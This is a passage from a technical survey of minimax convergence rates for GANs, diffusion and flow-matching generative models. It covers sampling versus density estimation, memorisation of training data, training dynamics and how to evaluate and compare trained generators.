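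That conclusion doesn't follow, because the example concerns the loss and not the estimator trained on it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also of the order of a squared distance, yet Belomestny and colleagues recover the full rate because the noise shrinks as the generator improves. Kunkel and Trabs bound the noise by its worst case, as Liang did. These results leave open whether a sharper analysis would remove the factor of two for Lipschitz discriminators.

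They also extend the theorem to ReLU discriminators, at a slightly slower rate. Nobody has a good estimate of how large a ReLU network must be to approximate every Lipschitz function while staying Lipschitz itself, so they allow the discriminator to be Hölder with an exponent s just below 1. The rate becomes n^(−s/(2d)), and the required network size grows quickly as s approaches 1. At s = 0.9, their theorem uses about n^4.5 discriminator weights, or 10^18 for 10,000 samples.

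## Are the optimal rates special to GANs?

GANs can attain the minimax rate, but so can much older methods. Since 2023, theorists have proved nearly the same result for diffusion models and flow matching, which now compete with GANs. If GANs do have a statistical advantage, it might come from only having to produce samples, which sounds easier than estimating a density.

### Is sampling easier than density estimation?

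Singh and colleagues judge a sampler by the loss between P and the distribution of its output with the n training points held fixed, averaged over training sets. Holding the points fixed matters because the output of a sampler that returns a randomly chosen training point has exactly the distribution P when averaged over all possible training sets, but only the empirical distribution for any one training set.

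They proved that the minimax risk of density estimation is at most C times the minimax risk of sampling, under four assumptions:

- The loss satisfies the triangle inequality up to the factor C. For adversarial losses C is 1, and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence it is 2.
- Some density estimator has a worst-case error over the class that tends to zero as the sample grows.
- We can draw as much noise as we like.
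- Some samplers come arbitrarily close to the minimax risk while producing only distributions in the class.

The proof fits a density estimator to m fake points from a near-optimal sampler. The estimate's error is at most C times the sum of the sampler's error and the error of estimating the sampler's distribution from m points. We can draw as many fake points as we like, so we can make the second error as small as we like. But the estimator is guaranteed to work only for distributions in the class, so the proof needs the fourth assumption. Singh and colleagues found this assumption mysterious because little was known about how good samplers behave over large classes.

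If the loss satisfies an ordinary triangle inequality, we can drop that assumption and lose at most a factor of 2. Let Q be the sampler's distribution and Q* the distribution in the class closest to Q. Since P is also in the class, Q* is at least as close to Q as P is, so by the triangle inequality, Q* is at most twice as far from P as Q is. If we accept estimates outside the class, Q itself is an estimate of P, so sampling is at least as hard as estimation, without the factor of 2.

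In the other direction, sampling is no harder than density estimation if we can draw samples from a near-optimal estimate. Kernel estimates are easy to sample from. For a bounded density on the cube, Singh and colleagues use rejection sampling. They draw a uniform point x and a uniform height between 0 and the density's maximum, and keep x if the height is below the density at x. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (Park, Moon and Kim, 2026) points out that we can sample from any estimate by applying some function to the training data and one uniform random number. The two tasks therefore have the same minimax risk when generators are unrestricted.

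In Singh and colleagues' worked example of a sampling rate, the denominator is misprinted as 2β + d instead of 2α + d. For d = 10, α = 2 and β = 1, the printed exponent is 3/12, but their own theorem rules out any exponent above the minimax value of 3/14.

None of this accounts for computing time. Rejection sampling on the unit cube takes, on average, as many tries per sample as the density's maximum value. If the density is a product of d factors that each peak at 2, it takes about 1,000 tries in ten dimensions and about 10^30 in a hundred. A trained GAN takes one pass through a network. According to *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025), normalising flows and autoregressive models, which generate one coordinate at a time, can both draw samples and evaluate their own density.

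### Diffusion models

Because sampling and density estimation are statistically equivalent, GANs have to be compared with every good density estimator as well as with other neural samplers. For evenly smooth densities on the cube, a truncated Fourier series attains the minimax rate. Among classical methods, GANs have a proven advantage only over linear estimators, and only for unevenly smooth densities under certain losses.

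A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a data point X_0 with Gaussian noise Z in varying proportions,

X_t = a_t X_0 + σ_t Z, with a_t² + σ_t² = 1,

where σ_t grows from 0 to nearly 1. A network learns the score, which is the gradient of log p_t, where p_t is the density of X_t. To generate a sample, we start from pure noise and run the process backwards, using the score to steer. We can't observe the score directly, but the score at x is the average of −Z/σ_t over all the ways in which X_t could have reached x. So we can train the network by least squares to predict −Z/σ_t. There is no discriminator, and training is a single minimisation.

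Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) showed in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that the total variation error of a diffusion model can fall as n^(−α/(2α+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Under Wasserstein-1 they obtained n^(−(α+1−δ)/(2α+d)) for any fixed δ > 0. Ignoring constants, with d = 10, α = 2 and δ = 0.1, a Wasserstein-1 error of 0.1 takes about 67,000 samples at this rate and 46,000 at the optimal rate.

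The total variation rate comes from the same balance as for the series estimator. A network with about ζ^d weights can approximate the score with a mean squared error of about ζ^(−2α)/σ_t². By Girsanov's theorem, the KL divergence between the true and generated distributions is at most about this error integrated over time, apart from small errors at the two ends of the process. Near the data σ_t² is about t, and integrating 1/t adds only a logarithmic factor. Up to that factor, the KL divergence is therefore at most about ζ^(−2α) plus the noise from fitting the weights, which is about ζ^d/n. These two terms are equal at the usual cutoff ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)), and total variation is at most about the square root of the KL divergence, which is ζ^(−α).

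Under Wasserstein-1 the error should have an extra factor of 1/ζ, which comes from the noise level. When noise of size σ remains, an error in the score can move a point by only about σ. The density at that stage has no detail finer than σ, so about σ^(−d) weights are enough, and fitting them causes an error of about (σ^(−d)/n)^(1/2) in total variation. Multiplying by the distance σ gives (σ^(2−d)/n)^(1/2). For d > 2 this is largest at the finest scale, σ = 1/ζ, where it equals (ζ^(d−2)/n)^(1/2), the stochastic error of the series estimator at β = 1. A single network has the same number of weights at every noise level, which is presumably why Oko and colleagues needed a modified form of training for this rate.

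Their theorem assumes that the density lies between two positive constants on the cube and is infinitely smooth near the boundary, and that training minimises the loss properly. The logarithmic factors in the network size are also large. The network in the proof has of order N log^8 N nonzero weights and log^4 N layers, where N = ζ^d. With 46,000 samples, N is about 2,100, which gives 26 billion weights in 3,500 layers, ignoring constants.

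Oko and colleagues extended the result to data on a d-dimensional plane in a larger space. A plane is much easier to handle than a curved surface because d + 1 noiseless points in general position determine it exactly. For curved surfaces, Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, report a 2024 theorem by Tang and Yang that a diffusion model attains the minimax Wasserstein-1 rate up to logarithmic factors if the surface is smooth enough. The theorem does not cover the error from running the backward process in finitely many steps.

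Later work has dealt with some of these idealisations. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) describes minimax results that use a kernel formula for the score, so no network has to be trained. It also cites Cai and Li (2025) for a minimax analysis of deterministic samplers that includes the sampling steps.

### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the random backward process with a deterministic one. In its simplest version, we draw noise Z and a data point X, and train a network by least squares to predict the velocity X − Z of a point moving in a straight line from Z to X. To generate a new sample, we start from noise and follow the learned velocities. *Flow matching achieves almost minimax optimal convergence* (2024) gives the same Wasserstein-1 rate as Oko and colleagues for Besov densities on a cube, with a suitable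 noise schedule.

Kunkel and Trabs (2025), in *On the minimax optimality of Flow Matching*, connected flow matching to kernel density estimation. If the network could compute any function, the least-squares problem on n training points would have an exact solution, which carries the noise onto the training points. If we stop when a fraction h of the path remains, the output is a random training point, shrunk slightly towards zero, plus Gaussian noise of size h, so its distribution is a Gaussian kernel estimate. They proved that the kernel estimate attains the optimal Wasserstein rate up to logarithms, and that flow matching with large enough networks does too.

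With Gaussian noise, this route benefits from only one derivative of the density under Wasserstein-1, as the calculation for instance noise showed. For d = 10 and α = 2, a huge, perfectly trained network would need about a million samples to reach an error of 0.1. To exploit a smoother density, the network has to be too small to fit the training points exactly, just as a GAN's discriminator has to be too weak to detect them.

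Two papers drop the smoothness assumption. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) gives Wasserstein-p rates for diffusion models that depend on the data's intrinsic dimension. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) does the same for flow matching, with bounds that hold with high probability and not just on average. Both papers describe their rates as minimax, but over a much larger class of distributions. Without smoothness, no method can improve on the empirical distribution's rate of n^(−1/d) under Wasserstein-1 when d is at least 3.

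The table compares these results, leaving out logarithms.

| Year | Method | Loss | Rate | Low-dimensional data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Diffusion | Total variation | n^(−α/(2α+d)) | No |
| 2023 | Diffusion | Wasserstein-1 | n^(−(α+1−δ)/(2α+d)) | Flat planes |
| 2024 | Flow matching | Wasserstein-1 | n^(−(α+1−δ)/(2α+d)) | No |
| 2025 | Flow matching, large networks | Wasserstein | Optimal | Surfaces covered by one chart |
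| 2026 | Diffusion, no smoothness | Wasserstein-p | n^(−1/d) for p = 1 | Yes |
| 2026 | Flow matching, no smoothness | Wasserstein-p | n^(−1/d) for p = 1 | Yes |

Like the GAN theorems, these apply to a network that minimises the training loss, and gradient descent may not find one. But the minimisation is at least an ordinary regression, with no second network maximising the objective.

### Conditional distributions

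Many generators produce an output for a given input, such as a picture for a caption. The statistical problem is to estimate the distribution of Y given X = x for every x, from n pairs (X_i, Y_i). Usually no two pairs share the same x, so we have to pool pairs with nearby values of x.

Suppose that x has d_x coordinates, and that the distribution of Y changes by at most a constant times |x − x′|^s in Wasserstein-1 between x and x′, with s at most 1. For an error of ε we can pool over cells of width ε^(1/s), of which there are ε^(−d_x/s). In each cell we need as many samples as for a single distribution. So the total is

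n = ε^(−(2α+d)/(α+1)) · ε^(−d_x/s),

where d is now the dimension of Y, at least 3. With d = 10, α = 2, three input coordinates and s = 1, an error of 0.1 takes 46,000 samples in each of 1,000 cells, or 46 million.

Park and colleagues proved that this is the minimax rate for the Wasserstein-1 error averaged over x, whatever the distribution of x. The rate can be different if the error is raised to a high power before averaging. A value of x with probability 1/n is missing from the data about 37% of the time, and the estimate there can then be badly wrong, which adds a term of order 1/n to the average. In the example, this term dominates only for powers above 7.7.

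Park and colleagues also closed the logarithmic gap between Niles-Weed and Berthet's bounds for ordinary density estimation under Wasserstein-1 in two dimensions. They showed that the rate is (log n / n)^(1/2) by combining perturbations at many scales. The estimators behind their upper bounds are classical and use no adversarial training.

Tamano and Imaizumi (2026), in *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning*, obtained the corresponding rate for a GAN. They estimate the distribution of the outcome that a person with given characteristics would have under a given treatment. Treatments in the data were not assigned at random, so the authors assume that treatment is as good as random among people with the same characteristics.

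Their loss averages the Wasserstein-1 distance over states, where a state is a combination of treatment and characteristics. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions would penalize some large errors too little. Suppose the outcome is 0 in one state and 1 in another, the states are 0.01 apart, and the estimate swaps the outcomes. The ordinary distance is only 0.01, because mass can move between the states, while the averaged distance is 1.

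With finitely many states, the GAN's exponent is the smaller of (α+1)/(2α+d) and 1/2, where d is the dimension of the noise. This is the same as the exponent for a single distribution. When the state varies continuously, the exponent becomes 1/(1/a + Σ 1/s_j), where a is the exponent for finitely many states and s_j is the smoothness in the state's j-th coordinate. If every s_j equals s, this agrees with the rate of Park and colleagues for d at least 3. Tamano and Imaizumi proved matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. If some kinds of people are ten times rarer in the data than in the target population, the effective sample size can fall to a tenth of the actual size.

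For continuous states, the guarantee applies most directly to a method that fits a separate generator in each cell, which would be 1,000 GANs in the example above. It extends to a single shared network only under the extra assumption that the network does nearly as well. Tamano and Imaizumi note that the rates describe minimisers, not the outcome of training.

Similar results exist for other losses. The same count of cells gives the minimax rate under total variation, n^(−1/(2+d/α+d_x/s)), which Tang and Yang (2025) quote in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*. They extend the theory to inputs and outputs that lie on surfaces, including the case where the output's surface changes with x. Their estimator combines adversarial learning with least squares.

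### Liang's conjecture

Liang conjectured that GANs have their statistical advantage on distributions with more structure than smoothness but no simple parametric form. A more elaborate discriminator doesn't help with parametric distributions. For distributions that are only smooth, a well-chosen generator class already gives the best rate, so tuning the two networks together doesn't improve it. Liang left open what counts as structure and acknowledged that statisticians may need to rethink which classes to study.

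For example, suppose that ten coordinates form five independent pairs, and that each pair has a density with two derivatives. The total variation error for one pair falls as n^(−1/3), so 125,000 samples give an error of about 0.02 per pair and at most 0.1 overall, ignoring constants. Estimating a general ten-dimensional density with two derivatives to an error of 0.1 would take 10 million samples.

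If we don't know which coordinates belong together, there are 945 possible pairings. We can fit a density for each and choose between them on a fresh sample, using discriminators built from Yatracos's sets. The chosen density's error is at most three times that of the best candidate, plus a term of order (log 945 / n)^(1/2), or about 0.007. This is a matched generator and discriminator in Liang's sense, and it uses structure that smoothness alone doesn't capture. But the fitted densities can all be kernel estimates, and none of the GAN theorems so far shows that training would recover the pairing by itself.

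Data on low-dimensional surfaces are the best-studied case in between. Stéphanovitch and colleagues' GAN attains the minimax rate there, while ordinary smoothing in the surrounding space does not. But Divol's kernel method and diffusion models also attain it under Wasserstein-1, so this advantage isn't specific to GANs. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* lists further examples for diffusion models, including minimax rates for a class with structured dependence between coordinates.

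Practice has also moved away from the GANs that the conjecture set out to explain. Mirafzali and Marinescu's survey describes flow and diffusion models as the main way to learn and sample from high-dimensional distributions, and it leaves GANs out of scope. Neither kind of model needs a discriminator, so a matched pair isn't necessary to exploit whatever structure in images these models use.

GANs can still do better on particular problems. In Tamano and Imaizumi's experiments, their GAN had an error of 0.209 on data from a job-training programme, compared with 0.299 for a flow model and 0.704 for a diffusion model. On an infant-health benchmark, the GAN's error was 0.286, again lower than the flow model's 0.433 and the diffusion model's 0.323, but a method based on random forests reached 0.203.

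## What does matching the rate say about a generator someone has trained?

The theorems on GANs bound the worst-case error, over a class of distributions, of the exact minimiser of a training objective, computed with networks of the right size. Someone who has trained a generator has one dataset, a guess at the network size, and one set of weights that may not be the exact minimiser. Even when training works perfectly, matching the rate doesn't rule out copying, because reproducing the training data is rate-optimal under a weak loss.

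### Replaying the training data

A generator that returns a randomly chosen training point samples from the empirical distribution. When the test functions have smoothness β above d/2, its error therefore falls as n^(−1/2), and no method has a faster rate. In ten dimensions, this covers every loss whose test functions have more than five derivatives. Under MMD with a bounded kernel, it holds in any dimension. Attaining the minimax rate under one of these losses is therefore not evidence that a generator can produce anything new.

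Singh and colleagues note that a generator which memorises its training set also gets the best possible score on many of the most straightforward practical evaluations. A GAN with a large generator can end up near this solution, because a large enough generator class can come arbitrarily close to the training sample in Wasserstein distance, as *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

Under Wasserstein-1, replaying the training data is far from optimal. With d = 10 and α = 2, its error shrinks as n^(−0.1), while the best methods achieve n^(−0.214). A generator that attains the better rate can't only replay training points, because any distribution on n points is at least about n^(−0.1) from a bounded density. Ignoring constants, that distance is 0.34 with 46,000 samples, so a generator within 0.1 of the truth is at least 0.24 from every distribution on the training points.

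A generator that matches the minimax rate may still copy training points some of the time. If 29% of its outputs are training points and the rest come from an optimal estimate, its error is at most 0.1 + 0.29 × 0.34, or about 0.2. For the generator to attain the minimax rate, the share of copies only has to shrink like n^(−0.11) as n grows.

Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, prevent replaying by restricting the generator g. They require a map h that recovers the noise from the output, so that h(g(u)) = u, and whose slope is at most K. Two noise points a distance r apart then have outputs at least r/K apart, so g can't squeeze much of the noise into the neighbourhood of n training points. The Wasserstein-1 distance from the generator to any distribution on those points is at least

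1 / (2K(1 + (2V_d n)^(1/d))),

where V_d is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball. For d = 10, K = 1 and 46,000 samples, this is 0.11. Their GAN's error is of order n^(−1/d), which is the best possible rate when the density need not be smooth. So it is no less accurate than a replayer, up to constants, and provably isn't one. For training, they suggest replacing the strict requirement with a penalty on the average gap between h(g(u)) and u.

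### Few distinct outputs

A generator can also produce only a few different images, even if none of them are in the training set. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, describe an earlier theorem that, for a discriminator with w weights, the training objective can be within ε of its best value even when the generator makes only about w·log w/ε² different images.

Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to test whether this happens in practice. If a generator makes N equally likely images, a batch of about 1.2√N images has an even chance of containing a duplicate. They drew a batch, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

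They trained several GANs on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For a standard model called DCGAN, a batch of about 400 generated faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which implies roughly 115,000 distinct faces. A generator that only reproduced its training images would have needed a batch of about 530, so DCGAN's output was less varied than its training data. The training images nearest to the duplicates looked clearly different from them, so DCGAN had not copied the duplicates from the training set. A GAN trained together with a network that maps images back to noise did better, producing duplicates at a batch size of about 1,000. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the batch size was 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars, which implies about 1,800 distinct cars.

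Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The implied number of faces grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off.

The test can underestimate a generator's diversity. A generator that returns one particular image 10% of the time will probably show a duplicate in a batch of 20, however varied its other outputs are. All of these models date from 2017 or earlier.

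The rate theorems avoid this failure by requiring the generator's densities to be smooth, or its slope to stay above a positive constant, so that it can't concentrate on a few outputs. An ordinary generator network has no such restriction.

### Reaching the minimum

Any shortfall in training adds directly to the bound in the oracle inequality, and it can raise the resulting bound on Wasserstein-1 error by more than the shortfall itself. In the theorem of Stéphanovitch and colleagues for surfaces, with d = 10 and α = 2, a loss of about 0.02 at β = 3 guarantees a Wasserstein-1 error of at most about 0.1. If training adds 0.1 to that loss, the guarantee weakens to 0.12^(3/5) ≈ 0.28.

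Gradient methods may not reach the minimum. Suppose every data point is 0, the generator outputs a single number x, and the discriminator computes f(t) = yt. The generator is trained to lower the loss xy and the discriminator to raise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size h at the same time, x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx, which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles about every 140 steps.

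*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this game to separate whether an equilibrium exists from whether training finds it. Game theory shows that approximate equilibria exist if the generator may be a mixture of several networks, and one larger network can imitate the mixture by using part of its noise to choose among them. These results don't show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

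According to *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), the plain method converges in only a few settings, mainly when the loss has bounded gradients and is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player. GAN losses are not of this kind. Averaging the weights during training doesn't help either, because the averaged network makes no sense as a model. The paper's remedy is to take some steps backwards. In the game above, suppose x uses step h and y uses −h, and then they swap. Each pair of steps multiplies both x and y by 1 − h², so the players approach the solution.

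Other results apply only near an equilibrium. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) sets out the usual method, which approximates the training dynamics there by a linear system. If all the eigenvalues of that system have negative real parts, training converges when it starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps. In the xy game the real parts are zero. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its past weights, and proves that this makes the real parts negative for the same kind of toy game. Such proofs don't show that training from random weights gets close to the equilibrium.

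*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient steps from random weights reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability if both players are sufficiently wide two-layer networks. The width must be of order n³ divided by the input dimension, which for 46,000 samples and ten inputs is about 10^13 units, ignoring other factors. The loss must also be convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's. The density networks of Liang and of Singh and colleagues seem to meet this condition, because their loss is linear in the density values and in the discriminator values. A sampler doesn't meet it, because the discriminator takes the sampler's output as its input, so the loss is generally not convex in that output.

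### Measuring the error

We can check a trained generator on fresh data by computing the Wasserstein-1 distance between n real test samples and a large set of generated ones. This estimate is off by about n^(−1/d), even if both distributions are uniform.

Liang (2019), in *Estimating Certain Integral Probability Metric (IPM)*, found that for Hölder test functions and β below d/2, smoothing both samples before estimating a generator's error gives the same rate as learning the distribution, and no method improves on that rate by more than a factor of about log n / log log n. In the running example, we can measure the generator's Wasserstein-1 error to within about 0.1 with 46,000 test samples, but the error we hoped to measure is itself about 0.1. Measuring it to within 0.02 takes about 85 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

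The proof again adds small ripples to the uniform density. There are about ζ^d of them, where ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)), and their heights are random numbers θ_k divided by √n. For Hölder test functions, the loss between the rippled density and the uniform one is ζ^(−(α+β)) times the average of |θ_k|. Liang draws the θ_k from one of two distributions that have the same moments up to order 2K but differ by about 1/K in the average of |θ_k|. The probability of the data is a polynomial in each θ_k, and its terms of order above 2K are negligible once K is about log n / log log n. So n samples are not enough to distinguish the two cases, although their losses differ by about ζ^(−(α+β))/K. The loss is measured against the uniform density, which is already known, so knowing the generator's density exactly would not help.

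### Squared distances are easier

Some distances are much easier to measure than to learn under. Singh, Sriperumbudur and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Quadratic Fourier Functionals*, studied squared distances of the form

Σ |z|^(2s) |c_z(P) − c_z(Q)|²,

along with similar sums that come from kernels. With s = 0 this is the squared L² distance, and with s = 1 it compares the slopes of the two densities. If both densities have Sobolev smoothness α, the typical error of the best estimate is of order n^(−1/2) when α ≥ 2s + d/4, and otherwise

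n^(−4(α−s)/(4α+d)).

The 2018 paper states the result for the mean squared error, which doubles the exponents. *Efficient Nonparametric Smoothness Estimation* (2016) had obtained the same upper bound and conjectured that it was optimal. The 2018 paper's lower bound needs α ≥ d/2, again to keep the densities positive, but only the upper bound matters for checking a generator.

With d = 10 and α = 2, and ignoring constants, about 32,000 samples are enough to measure the squared L² distance to within 0.01, and so to tell whether a generator is about 0.1 away from the truth. Learning the density to an L² error of 0.1 takes 10 million. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) gives the matching limit, that no test can reliably detect an L² difference much smaller than n^(−2α/(4α+d)).

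The estimate converges faster because its errors partly cancel. We can split the sample in half, estimate each coefficient separately from each half, and multiply the two results. The product is an unbiased estimate of the squared coefficient. For coefficients near zero, its error is of order 1/n and is as often positive as negative, so over ζ^d frequencies the errors add up to only about ζ^(d/2)/n. When we learn a density, the squared errors of the coefficients add up without cancelling, so the total is about ζ^d/n. Because the noise is smaller, the estimate can include frequencies up to n^(2/(4α+d)) instead of n^(1/(2α+d)).

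This doesn't contradict Liang's theorem. The Hölder loss sums absolute values, which have no such unbiased estimate because of their kink at zero. Liang's two kinds of ripple have the same average of θ_k², so their squared L² distances from uniform also agree on average, and only the average of |θ_k| distinguishes them.

The adversarial loss with mean-square Sobolev test functions is also easy to estimate, since its square is the sum above with s = −β. The 2016 estimator works for negative s too, where the formula gives an error of n^(−1/2) whenever α + 2β ≥ d/4. So Hölder and Sobolev test functions of the same smoothness give the same minimax rate for learning the density but very different rates for estimating the loss. A Lipschitz function has a bounded mean-square slope, so Wasserstein-1 is at most a constant times the Sobolev loss with β = 1 (on a cube with opposite faces joined). A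 small estimate of the Sobolev loss therefore implies a small Wasserstein-1 error.

The formula assumes that both densities are smooth, but a trained generator's density may not be. In that case, we have to measure its high frequencies directly from generated samples, which takes only computing time.

### Choosing between generators

We can choose between two generators without knowing either one's error. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any bounded class of test functions, we can use held-out data to pick a generator whose loss is at most three times the other's, plus a small ε. One way is to find the test function whose averages under the two generators differ most, compute its average over the held-out data, and pick the generator whose average is closer. This requires estimating only one average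 from the data, so about 500 samples suffice for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, ignoring constants.

The factor of three comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose we pick Q_1, and Q_2 has loss e. On the chosen function, the data are within e of Q_2 and at least as close to Q_1, so the two generators are at most 2e apart. Q_1 is then at most 3e from the truth. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can do better than a factor of three when the test functions are 0–1 valued and form a very rich class, as they do for total variation. For smaller classes, such as half-spaces, held-out data can rank models to any precision.

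When the loss is total variation, this method also detects a generator that replays its training points. The function that best separates this generator from a smooth one equals 1 at those points and 0 elsewhere, and its average over fresh data is 0.

Aiyer and colleagues also show that no such comparison is possible for KL divergence, even up to a constant factor. If a model gives zero probability to an event that happens once in a billion samples, its KL divergence is infinite, but a realistic test set would almost never contain that event.

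Comparing generators also helps us choose the network sizes, which depend on the unknown smoothness α. For example, if d = 10, β = 1 and the true α is 2, setting the series estimator's cutoff as if α were 5 makes the bias fall only as n^(−0.15). An error of 0.1 then takes about 4.6 million samples instead of 46,000. If we assume α = 1, there is too much noise, and the same error takes a million samples. We can choose the series estimator's cutoff by cross-validation, but the usual score requires density values, which a GAN doesn't provide. For GANs, we can instead train several of different sizes on half the data and compare them in pairs on the other half. This multiplies the error by about three but doesn't change the rate. The best test function for each pair may be hard to compute, but finding it requires only generated samples.

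### Constants and the hardest density

The sample sizes quoted for the rates ignore constants, whose effect we can check on the cube. We take β = 1 and the densities with Σ |z|⁴ |c_z|² ≤ 1, and count exactly the frequencies that the series estimator keeps. In ten dimensions, keeping |z|² up to 5, its error bound reaches 0.1 at about 550,000 samples, compared with 46,000 from the rate alone. In twenty dimensions, keeping |z|² up to 4, the bound reaches 0.1 at about 11 million samples, compared with 100 million from the rate alone. So ignoring constants can give a sample size that is too low or too high. For data on unknown surfaces, Divol's constants do not depend on D, which suggests that the exponential growth in some other proofs comes from the proof methods rather than the problem.

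The rate also describes the worst density at each sample size, and that density changes as n grows. The ripples in the lower bound have frequency n^(1/(2α+d)), because more data make coarser ripples detectable. For a fixed Sobolev density, the sum Σ |z|^(2α)|c_z|² is finite, so the part beyond the cutoff ζ shrinks to zero as ζ grows, and the bias falls faster than ζ^(−(α+β)). A slightly lower cutoff then reduces the noise as well. When β < d/2, the error on any such density therefore falls faster than the minimax rate, though the improvement need not be a power of n.

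Singh and colleagues simulated both situations. In one, the true density consisted of six randomly chosen Fourier waves, and the error of the series estimator fell as n^(−1/2), as for any problem with a fixed number of unknowns. In the other, the number of waves grew with n, and the error fell as n^(−1/3), the rate the theory predicts for the weights they used. They computed the loss exactly from the coefficients and did not train a GAN.

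### Error against sample size

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Regularity and Generalization of One-Step Wasserstein-guided Generative Models*, ran a similar experiment with a neural generator. Their method, DeepParticle, trains one network to turn noise into samples, as a GAN does, but it computes the Wasserstein-2 distance to the data directly instead of training a discriminator. For data from certain physical equations, they prove an error of at most order n^(−1/4) in fewer than four dimensions and n^(−1/d) in more than four. They tested this in one dimension, with 30 runs at each of 30 sample sizes between 100 and 10,000, and the error fell slightly faster than n^(−1/4). They remark that few papers on such models check their rates numerically.

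The experiment supports the bound but can't show whether the generator exploits smoothness. The raw sample's general guarantee under Wasserstein-2 in one dimension is also n^(−1/4), so a generator that only replayed its training data would do just as well by this standard.

A test in ten dimensions would be more informative. For α = 2 under Wasserstein-1, going from 1,000 to a million samples divides the error by 4.4 at the minimax rate, by 3.7 at the rate in Chae's theorem, and by 2.0 for a replayer. In a simulation the true density is known, which avoids the difficulty of measuring the loss from real samples. Such an experiment could distinguish a GAN that smooths its data from one that copies it, but separating Chae's rate from the minimax rate would need very precise measurements.
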